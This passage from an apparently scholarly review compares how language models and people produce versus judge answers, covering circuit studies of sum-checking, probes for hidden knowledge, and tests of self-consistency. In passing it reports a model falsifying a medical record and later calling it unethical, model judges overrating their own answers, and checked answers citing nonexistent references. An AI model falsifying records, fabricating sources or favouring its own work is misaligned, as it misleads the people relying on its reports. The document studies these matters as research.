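Any change of wording will shift the probabilities a little, so the researchers also swapped the writing prompt for another writing prompt. A close paraphrase moved the probabilities by an average distance of 0.010, while a rating prompt moved them by 0.034, about three and a half times as far. But when they used four writing prompts, including one from a parent whose child wanted to hear a poem, the distances between those prompts were as large as 0.024. Switching to a rating prompt gave distances from 0.028 to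 0.040. On average, switching from writing to rating moved the probabilities 1.8 times as far as switching between these writing prompts. In four other models, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.1.

The effect is consistent but small. Even after a rating prompt, the probabilities of a poem's tokens correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 with the original ones. The difference was largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the poem went on.

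This is a change in probabilities, not a difference in ability. The model never rated the poems, so the result doesn't show whether it judged poems better or worse than it wrote them. The shift may not be due to the model's switch from writer to reader. Poems that people submit for an opinion may differ from poems that a chatbot writes on request, and a model trained to predict text should then predict slightly different words. To compare abilities, researchers would have to collect the model's ratings and check them against an independent measure of the poems' quality.

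### Which human explanations the results support

Hu and colleagues show that production can lag behind comprehension in a learner with no mouth and no wish to talk. Physical ability and the wish to talk may still affect production in children. A physical impairment was enough to stop Lenneberg's boy from speaking.

The models support the idea that choosing one word among many is enough to create a gap. So did the neural network that D'Souza and colleagues built, which also had no articulation. However, Sieker and Zarrieß found a gap in some models when there were only two words to choose from, so the number of candidates can't be the only cause in models. Another cause seems to be a favourite word that is hard to override. Children may have such favourites too, but these experiments did not test children.

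These results are little help in explaining why children sometimes use a form correctly before they understand it. The pronoun study is the most relevant, because one explanation of that gap is that listeners have to consider why the speaker chose those words. But models matched people too rarely, and their results depended too much on the prompt, to support that explanation or count against it.

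The models trained on speech to children are relevant to Bates, Dale and Thal's objection that children may do well on tests of speech by reusing memorised patterns. One completed 93% of children's sentence beginnings acceptably, but chose the sentence with correct agreement only 59% of the time, not far above guessing. So a learner can produce good short sentences with a weak grasp of a rule that longer ones would need. Experiments on two-year-olds would be needed to show whether they do the same.

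## Whether a model judges and generates with the same internal machinery

A language model uses the same weights to write an answer and to judge one, but writing and judging may still be separate abilities. Some of the weights may matter a great deal when the model does arithmetic and have almost no effect on its judgment of an answer. Plaut's small network worked a little like this, since it relied more heavily on a different set of shared connections for each of its two kinds of word.

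To find out which parts of a model do what, researchers look inside models whose weights are public. These models are stacks of layers, 28 or 32 of them in the first four models described below. For every token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Each layer has a dozen or more attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Information can move forward through the text and up the layers, but not back down the layers, so a head in layer 12 can't use anything the model works out in layer 22, even at an earlier token.

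### How small models check a sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four models simple word problems with worked solutions. For example, if Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, the solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 13 apples". The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", so that the model continues with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". To create an error, the researchers changed one of the two 13s to another number, such as 16.

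The models were Qwen-2.5 and a version of it trained for mathematics (1.5 billion weights each), Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion). All are tiny by current standards. The researchers then looked for each model's circuit, meaning the small set of internal connections that accounts for its verdicts. The basic method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a solution with an error and record its internal values.
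2. Run it on the same solution without the error.
3. Run the second solution again, but replace the values of one component with the recorded ones. If the verdict shifts towards "invalid", that component carries information about the error.

Testing every connection this way would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster method that estimates all the effects at once. They started with the 100 connections with the largest estimated effects and added 20 at a time, until the set alone reproduced the model's preference between "valid" and "invalid" to within 1%. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They repeated the search for eight wordings of the problem and kept the connections that recurred.

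Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the point where the solution gives the final answer. They included what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare the digits of the final answer with the digits of the sum. When the solution contained "5 + 8 = 13" followed by "16 apples", one such head in Qwen-2.5 linked the two 1s strongly but not the 3 and the 6.

Someone who checks a solution this way never has to add 5 and 8, so she should miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples". The models did miss such errors. In the table, a model scores only if it rejects the flawed solution and accepts the sound one.

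| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The version of Qwen trained for mathematics was nearly perfect at spotting mismatched numbers but the worst at spotting a wrong sum stated consistently. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the attention patterns that a few consistency heads show when the numbers don't match, strengthened them about threefold, and inserted them while the models read solutions with a repeated error. The models then caught many more of the errors.

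### Why the verdict misses the sum

When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models continued with the right number every time. A separate search found that the connections responsible for adding were mostly in the higher layers. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct sum from a model's internal values. In Qwen-2.5 it succeeded only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. These heads compare the numbers before the model has computed the sum, so they can't use it.

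Qwen-2.5 reads "16" as two tokens, "1" and "6". When a solution contains the error "5 + 8 = 16", the model has worked out by layer 22 at the "1" token that the next digit should be 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the internal values from that point and added them to layer 1 at the "6" token, so that the early layers had both the correct digit and the written one. Accuracy at detecting repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much.

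The patch also worked well in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini but helped Llama-3.2 only modestly. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the simplicity of their method. Llama-3.2 also reads a two-digit number as one token, so the method's use of the second digit can't have worked in quite the same way.

The part of Qwen-2.5 that judges the answer doesn't seem to contain a conflicting answer to 5 + 8, and it could use the sum once the sum was available to it. This is closer to pure alexia, in which people can't use their knowledge of spelling when they read.

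The circuit search is weaker evidence than the patch. The researchers searched only with solutions that the model had judged correctly and in which comparing two numbers was enough to find the error, so they were likely to find heads that compare numbers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with circuits for a task in which the small model GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In one set of tests, the circuits agreed with the full model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine the arithmetic circuits, but their result is a reason not to assume that a circuit found on successes also explains failures. The scores on repeated errors don't depend on any circuit, and the patch changed the failures themselves.

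### Right answers that a model never gives

A model can work out a sum, but it must have stored a fact to recall it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inside-Out* whether models store more facts than their answers reveal. They gave three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

They measure knowledge by ranking. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, give every answer a score, and calculate

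K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and its value depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability of generating the answer, and another is the probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, the researchers trained a probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the values in one of the model's layers. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by more than chance would explain.

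They give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
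| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model would usually answer "BMW". Its verdicts were more accurate than its usual answer but couldn't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group", while the probe got all eight pairs right.

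The probe gave the highest K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's K in relative terms (as 0.7 is 40% higher than 0.5). The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3. Among the external scores, the probability of "True" always did best, so these models also judged answers better than they generated them.

Gekhman and colleagues had each model answer every question about 1,000 times. For 56% of the questions, none of the answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model's probability of generating the added answer was below 1%. An answer with a 0.3% chance on each attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of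 the time, so most of these answers probably had a lower chance than that.

This resembles recognition without recall, as when someone who can't think of Canberra picks it out of a list. In the earlier calculation with a single strength, the person would have given any answer that felt stronger than all its rivals. Here the probe can score an answer above every rival even though the model almost never gives it, so the two scores can't reflect the same quantity.

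The parallel with human recognition fails because a person who picks Canberra makes the choice herself, whereas in this experiment a probe made it. Researchers had trained the probe on answers they had already marked as right or wrong. A closer human case would be a patient who can't choose between Canberra and Sydney while a scientist reads the right answer from her brain scan, and we would hesitate to say that she recognised it.

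Another difference was that the added answers came from a database, so they named real people and companies, while the model may have invented some of the wrong names. A probe that merely scored real names higher would then sometimes rank the right answer first even though the model didn't know the fact.

Phrase frequency may also explain part of the gap, because "BMW" appears far more often than "Volvo Buses". Rodriguez and colleagues corrected for this in Gemma-2-9B by subtracting the log probability that the model gives the same answer when asked for a wrong one. On questions about members of a category, the chance that a right answer outranked a wrong one rose from 66.9% to 81.2%, without any training. But phrase frequency can't explain why Gekhman and colleagues' probe also did better than the models' own verdicts.

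### How facts arrive and fade

The experiments so far tested existing models without training them further. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models new facts and tracked how judging and generating developed. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a substance that cures a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight models of about 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences alone, so the models never practised answering or judging questions about the facts.

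The models' verdicts became accurate before their answers did. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, accuracy collapsed for answers but fell more slowly for verdicts and then levelled off. A single store of facts could produce both results. If a verdict needs only a weak trace of a fact and an answer needs a strong one, verdicts will become accurate earlier and stay accurate longer, just as Lashley's rats could still run the simple maze after they could no longer run the complicated one.

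In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer. The models stopped generating the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. A single memory could produce this result, though it looks like two memories that no longer match. Suppose the old answer keeps a strength of 3 and the new one reaches 5. A model that generates the strongest answer and accepts any answer above 2 will always generate the new answer and accept both.

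### Practising one side

If judging and producing are separately trainable, training a model on one should leave the other unchanged. A method published by Li and colleagues in 2023 improved both on average, but this result can't show whether the two are separately trainable, because every training example contained both an answer and a verdict on it.

Rodriguez and colleagues' 2026 method trains a model to give higher probability to the answers it judges more favourably, after correcting for how common the answers are. Training also uses some examples with known answers and verdicts. The table shows one version of the method. The producing score is the chance that a right answer has a higher corrected probability than a wrong one. The judging score is the share of the model's verdicts that are correct.

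| Task (model) | Producing, before | Producing, after | Judging, before | Judging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions (Gemma-4-31B) | 72.9% | 94.2% | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Naming members of a category (Gemma-2-9B) | 81.2% | 92.3% | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| Following detailed instructions (Gemma-2-9B) | 78.2% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 67.5% |

In the last row the two scores moved in opposite directions, which could not happen if a single quantity determined both. But the test had only 20 prompts, and a second version of the method, with a different correction, raised both scores (to 85.1% and 63.6%). When Rodriguez and colleagues also re-ran the 2023 method, Gemma's verdict score on the Python task rose from 71.4% to 88.2%, but its producing score rose only from 72.9% to 74.9%. So training can improve one much more than the other. These producing scores come from ranking existing answers,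 so they don't show that the models would write better ones.

Training a model on only one of the two tasks is a cleaner test. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used three sizes of Qwen-2.5. They rewarded one copy of each for solving mathematics problems and another only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. They then tested both copies on new problems and had them judge solutions written by a different model.

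| Size of model | Problems solved after practice at solving | Problems solved after practice at judging | Verdicts before practice | Verdicts after practice at solving | Verdicts after practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on judging made the models about as good at solving problems as training on solving did. The largest model trained on judging also needed only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Training on solving did not improve the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle one's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge helps a model solve problems but not the reverse, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts improved almost as much from training on solving as from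 training on judging.

The result may be lopsided partly because judging a solution often means working through the problem, so a model that practises judging also practises solving. Rewarding a model for right answers does less to train it to look for wrong ones. With the invented language, people benefited more from practice at producing, so which kind of practice helps more probably depends on what each involves.

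### Larger models and models that reason first

Bertolazzi and colleagues left larger models to future research, and their result may not carry over to models that reason in writing before giving a verdict. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 becomes part of the text, and the lowest layers can read it. The consistency heads could then compare it with Jane's 16 apples. A model that has to reply in one word can't write out the 13 first, so part of the separation in small models may come from the demand for an immediate verdict.

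However, Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which models appeared to check their reasoning but the check had little effect on the final answer. There is also some evidence that reasoning models have specialised components. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) identifies attention heads whose activity distinguishes straightforward reasoning steps from other steps, such as verification. This is a correlation, and the same heads may also help to solve problems.

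Davidson and colleagues looked for their pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models, whose training they could not control. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024, assuming that people write most about share prices and least about lottery numbers. For old or obscure events, the models could neither give nor judge the answer. As coverage increased, they became able to judge the answer and then to give it as well, though they never fully reached this last stage with lottery numbers. The smaller models showed the same order, and a single store of facts, some held more strongly than others, could again explain it.

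*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge each step of their own solutions to difficult math problems and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The share of correct verdicts was consistently higher than the share of correct steps, which the paper takes as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this comparison favors the verdicts, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right can also get 60% of its verdicts right by approving every step. Scoring above that shows some ability to find mistakes, but not that finding them is easier than avoiding them.

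### Which kind of separation the evidence supports

The best-supported of the four meanings of "separate" is that judging and generating use different processes. When small models had to give a one-word verdict on a sum, they compared the written numbers instead of using their own ability to add.

The evidence that models judge and generate from different knowledge is weak. In Qwen-2.5, the verdict improved once the early layers received the sum that the higher layers had computed. The invented facts reached both answers and verdicts through the same sentences. Gekhman and colleagues found information that models don't use in their answers, but they found it with a probe, so it isn't evidence that judgement has its own store of knowledge.

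Checking and adding seem to depend on partly different places in these small networks, the equivalent of different brain tissue. But the circuits for checking also include some connections in the higher layers, and the patching experiments tested only the models' verdicts, not their addition. A stronger test would disable the consistency heads and see whether the model can still add, and separately disable the connections for adding and see whether it can still spot mismatched numbers. Anyone with a copy of these models could run both tests, whereas neurologists have to wait for patients with the right injuries.

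Judging and solving can be trained separately only in part, because practice at judging carried over to solving, though practice at solving carried over much less reliably to judging.

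## The claim that language models reverse the human pattern

The prerequisite argument holds only if language models produce expert-level work that they can't reliably judge and people do not do the same. Two groups of researchers have run experiments that support it. Both conclude that models succeed and fail in combinations that people don't show, so their case depends on how people do on the same tests. The first group measured human performance only in part, and the second didn't measure it.

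### The Generative AI Paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always need a basic understanding first. For a task t, they put the hypothesis like this:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is a score for generating, u is a score for understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis holds if we would expect a person who generates as well as the model to score more than ε higher than the model on understanding.

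The hypothesis can hold even if the model judges better than it produces. Suppose a person and a model both write a good summary 60% of the time, but the person picks the right summary from a list 90% of the time and the model 75%. If ε is 10 points, the hypothesis holds. A real reversal, in which the model judges worse than it produces, would be a stronger finding.

West and colleagues first tested understanding with 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and drawing inferences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a response to each question and also picked the right response from several options. Paid online workers judged the written responses and answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. In 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did as well as or better than people at writing responses but worse than people at choosing them. In 7 sets,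 both models did.

The human score for writing came from crowd workers' ratings of the reference answers that other people had originally written for each set. Because the people who wrote were not the people who chose, the study did not measure any individual's gap between producing and judging. Both the models' responses and the reference answers scored high for correctness. Workers often preferred GPT-4's responses because they were longer, more elegant and more informative, but the original writers may not have been aiming for these qualities.

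GPT-4 failed most when the researchers made the wrong options harder to spot. On XSUM, a set of summaries, it picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. People remained accurate when the errors were subtle.

Hu and Frank suggest that such hard options may explain why West and colleagues found choosing to be the weaker skill. Tempting wrong options can have this effect, as the earlier calculation about recall showed. But the difficulty of the options doesn't explain why people did much better than GPT-4 on the same summaries. It can't explain most of the other results either, because West and colleagues wrote hard options for only two of the 13 sets.

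West and colleagues also questioned models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one. In the main version of this test, a model might write an article from a one-sentence summary and then pick the best summary of its article. People answered the same questions more accurately, but they were answering about the model's text, not their own. West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing. That is plausible for simple questions about a story someone has just written, but less plausible for questions about quality, since Berg's circus professionals had no advantage in judging their own acts.

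For images, West and colleagues reasonably assumed that an average person could not match the pictures made by the program Midjourney. But they tested understanding with other programs, such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, so a weak score shows that one program could not judge what another had made. The judging programs were right more often than Midjourney was, just as people usually judge better than they produce.

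West and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might produce well but judge badly. The first is that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. The second is that a model learns from far more text than any person does, so it can often reuse a solution that a person would have to work out. Reading Wikipedia alone would take a person over 32 years. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers did not test either. They also cite earlier studies in which models found mistakes in their own output.

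### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding" after the fake villages said to be only facades. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but does not understand.

An exam uses a few questions to stand in for thousands. To explain why this works for people, Mancoridis and colleagues describe someone's grasp of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 to everything the person would accept as a valid use of the concept and 0 to everything else. The correct function is f*. F_h is the set of all the functions that people might have, right or wrong. A keystone is a minimal set of examples S with this property:

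(f ∈ F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for all x ∈ S) ⟹ f = f*

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others accept any poem of three lines. A single poem about snow with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because everyone who misunderstands haikus will accept it. A model that accepts only poems about frogs would reject this poem and pass the test, even though its rule for haikus is wrong. The test cannot catch this mistake because no person makes it.

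Exams designed for people are therefore reliable tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. The researchers then measured how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly by having it classify examples, generate new ones that met extra requirements, and edit examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

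| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying. Someone who guesses gets half of yes/no questions right, so after doubling, 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing. They did not double the other two rates because guessing hardly ever produces a valid example.

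Halving all three rates is an easy mistake, and it would make the models seem wrong only 20% of the time at generating and editing. The captions rule this out, and so does a result from Gemini 2.0. When it generated examples in game theory, its failure rate was 1.00 with a standard error of 0, which makes sense if every attempt failed. If 1.00 meant that half of them had failed, the standard error could not be 0.

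These results don't clearly reverse the human pattern. The models made fewer errors judging examples than producing them, but they did worse at judging after the correction for guessing. The large gap is between defining a concept and using it, and writing a definition is a kind of producing.

The paper's opening example fits the human pattern, because GPT-4o, like the boy with the fish, judged better than it produced. It correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote words that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that they did not.

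### Would people fail in the same way?

Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeated the claim in 2026. However, people took part in Mancoridis and colleagues' study only to write or label examples and to grade the models' work. The researchers did not measure how well people who defined a concept could then use it. To argue that the tasks were not too hard for people, they present examples selected to illustrate mistakes people typically wouldn't make. These examples may show that some of the models' failures look strange, but they don't show how often people fail.

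Physics students can state a law without being able to use it. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics that requires no calculation. One question is about a large truck that hits a small car. By Newton's third law, each pushes on the other equally hard, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck pushes harder. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, was surprised by how badly his own students did on questions like these, and then gave them two exam questions about electric circuits. Many could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but could not predict what would happen to the light bulbs in a simple one when someone closed a switch.

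So neither reciting a law nor solving the standard problems is a keystone. This undermines the assumption that defining a concept correctly is a keystone, though not the formal definition of a keystone, which only describes what one would have to do. The assumption may be close to true for haikus, since anyone who knows the definition can check a poem by counting, but it is much more doubtful for the sunk cost fallacy.

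The Force Concept Inventory also supports Mancoridis and colleagues' view that people's misunderstandings are predictable. Its wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold, and the test would be much less useful if students' mistakes were unpredictable. A student who thinks that the truck pushes harder will probably also think that a bus pushes harder than a bicycle. GPT-4o's mistakes about rhyme do not seem to have come from a consistent misconception like this.

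Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one definition is too little to go on. In a further analysis, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications before checking whether the model could answer 10 more questions about the concept. Requiring more correct answers first helped only modestly. But someone who gets each question right 95% of the time will get all 10 right only about 60% of the time, and without results from people it is hard to know what a good score would be.

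Some tasks were also difficult for reasons that had little to do with the concept being tested. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To use this concept, a model had to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. A person who can define the term might need several attempts to make such a table.

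For the psychological biases, the correct answers were a matter of opinion. Psychologists read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three of them voted on whether the writer showed a particular bias, such as naive cynicism. The models' failure rate for classifying averaged about 0.69 on these posts, compared with 0.42 in game theory. Mancoridis and colleagues don't report how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, which would be an obvious human baseline.

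They also tested whether models contradict themselves. Nine models produced examples and non-examples of each concept, then classified them in a separate query. In another test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded versions to which it had added a subtle error. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the expected one. The percentages are half the published scores because the researchers doubled both.

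| Model | Verdicts on its own examples | Verdicts on its own exam answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Average of all nine | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the second score a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer has misunderstood the concept either when answering or when grading. But this counts every slip as a misunderstanding. It would even count a mistake that a good student makes in an exam and catches when she checks her work.

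The two scores do not seem to measure the same weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst on its own examples but the best on its own exam answers, and across the nine models the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5.

### What a fair comparison needs

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines are often unfair. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, he recommends limiting the machine in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways the machine is limited, and adapting the task to the person or machine doing it.

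In the rhyme example, GPT-4o judged its lines in a new query, with no record of having written them. A person would remember writing her lines and might defend them, or might already know which rhyme was weak. To match GPT-4o's conditions, researchers could find people who can explain the ABAB scheme, have them complete a verse in one attempt without corrections, and ask them to judge it weeks later among other people's verses. If they nearly always succeeded at both tasks, GPT-4o's failure would be as strange as Mancoridis and colleagues believe.

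Testing people matters because we tend to overestimate their abilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called anthropofabulation, the tendency to compare nonhuman performance with an inflated idea of human competence. We risk doing this if we assume that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, or that nobody who can define a concept would misuse it.

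The same instructions can place different demands on people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python program. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, which may make the task easier for them.

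A defender of models could explain away any failure this way, so there must be a limit on what counts as an extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf suggest treating a failure as evidence about the ability if its cause lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes, and not otherwise. Applying this test usually means looking inside the model, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did with small models that checked sums.

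Researchers also have to match the time available for thinking. A person answering a multiple-choice question can think for as long as the experimenter allows, but a model that has to answer in one word cannot. Millière and Rathkopf note that the same model may fail a problem with a short chain of reasoning and solve it with a longer one, so failing with the short chain is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

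Hu and Frank tested how much the form of the task matters in 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. One type of trick problem asked how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people first think of $3, but the answer is $1.50. The models either wrote an answer freely or chose between two options, which the researchers measured by comparing the options' probabilities. On number puzzles, the models found choosing easier than writing, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. Size had no reliable effect on the trick problems, because larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer.

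Hu and Frank measured choosing without asking the model for a verdict, whereas West and colleagues asked models a question and had them pick an option. This difference, along with the hard options, may be why one study found choosing easier than producing and the other found it harder.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares how people and three models worded rules for puzzles that show coloured grids before and after a change, using 2,456 rules from people and 914 from the models. Some rules were correct but not what the puzzle's designers had intended. Words about objects became notably rarer in the models' rules of this kind, but not in people's. This modestly supports the idea that people and models go wrong in different ways, and it is better evidence than selected examples because people did the puzzles too.

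### Newer measurements

Later studies include stronger models, but they don't settle whether models are better at judging or producing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were self-consistent about 491 concepts. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question.

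Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected each score for chance:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A model that agrees with itself 75% of the time on yes/no questions scores 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. The ten models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. Some of this difference may come from a tendency to say yes, which the researchers admit they have not fully separated from consistency. Part of the inconsistency is also noise. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 8% of the outcomes differed from the most common outcome for that test.

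These agreement scores cannot show whether models judge better or worse than they produce. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed some of its attributes, including that it is clearly marked and strategically important. It then rejected its own answer. The agreement score is the same whether the list was too generous or the verdict was too strict.

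Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that a model's agreement with itself is a poor guide to whether it is right. They measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. This pattern appeared between models but not between concepts within a single model, so it rests on only ten models. It also depended heavily on a test of whether a model approves its own correct answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. A model that approves such an answer counts as consistent, although a careful judge would object to the reasoning.

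Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *UQ* that models, like people, were better at judging answers than producing them. They wanted models to help check answers to unsolved questions, so they first tested them on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered only 20% correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were correct. More capable models improved faster at judging than at answering.

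The two percentages are not comparable because most of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer without reading it would be right about 80% of the time. Nie and colleagues published more detailed results for another sample of 500 answers, which imply that about 65 were right. The table shows four judges and a hypothetical judge that rejects every answer. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the other published figures.

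| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 91% | 89% | 22% |
| o3-mini, simple question | 97% | 87% | 24% |
| o3, simple question | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| o3, nine checks that an answer had to pass | 34% | 11% | 82% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly everything, right or wrong. Only o3 distinguished right answers from wrong ones to a useful extent. Under the earlier calculation's bell-curve assumptions, a judge that accepts 78% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones would pick the right answer from a pair about 74% of the time. This is well above chance, but a single store of knowledge could produce both this score and the 20% score for answering.

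The judges were also biased. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated everyone's. The series of checks removed most of this bias in o3. But when Nie and colleagues applied the checks to unsolved questions and had people examine 91 of the answers that passed, only 10 were correct. Many of the others cited references that do not exist.

With a simple prompt, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately. This looks like a double dissociation, but the two models may differ in strictness as well as in knowledge. When most answers are wrong, a strict judge scores better than a lenient one with the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

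The prerequisite argument requires a case in which a model produces excellent work but judges that work poorly. Humanity's Last Exam is not such a case, because the models' answers were mostly wrong. Sieker and Zarrieß came closer with their German stories, in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but misjudged some of the completed sentences. However, choosing between two small words takes little expertise, and children also use some forms correctly before they can interpret them.

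## What the comparison says about a model that acts against its own judgement

When a model falsifies a medical record and later judges the falsification unethical, people ask whether it cares. GPT-4o showed a similar gap when it wrote lines that did not rhyme and then judged that they did not, but nobody asked whether it cared about rhyme. Whether the false record shows indifference depends on why the model's action fell short of its judgement.

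### Inability, slips and choices

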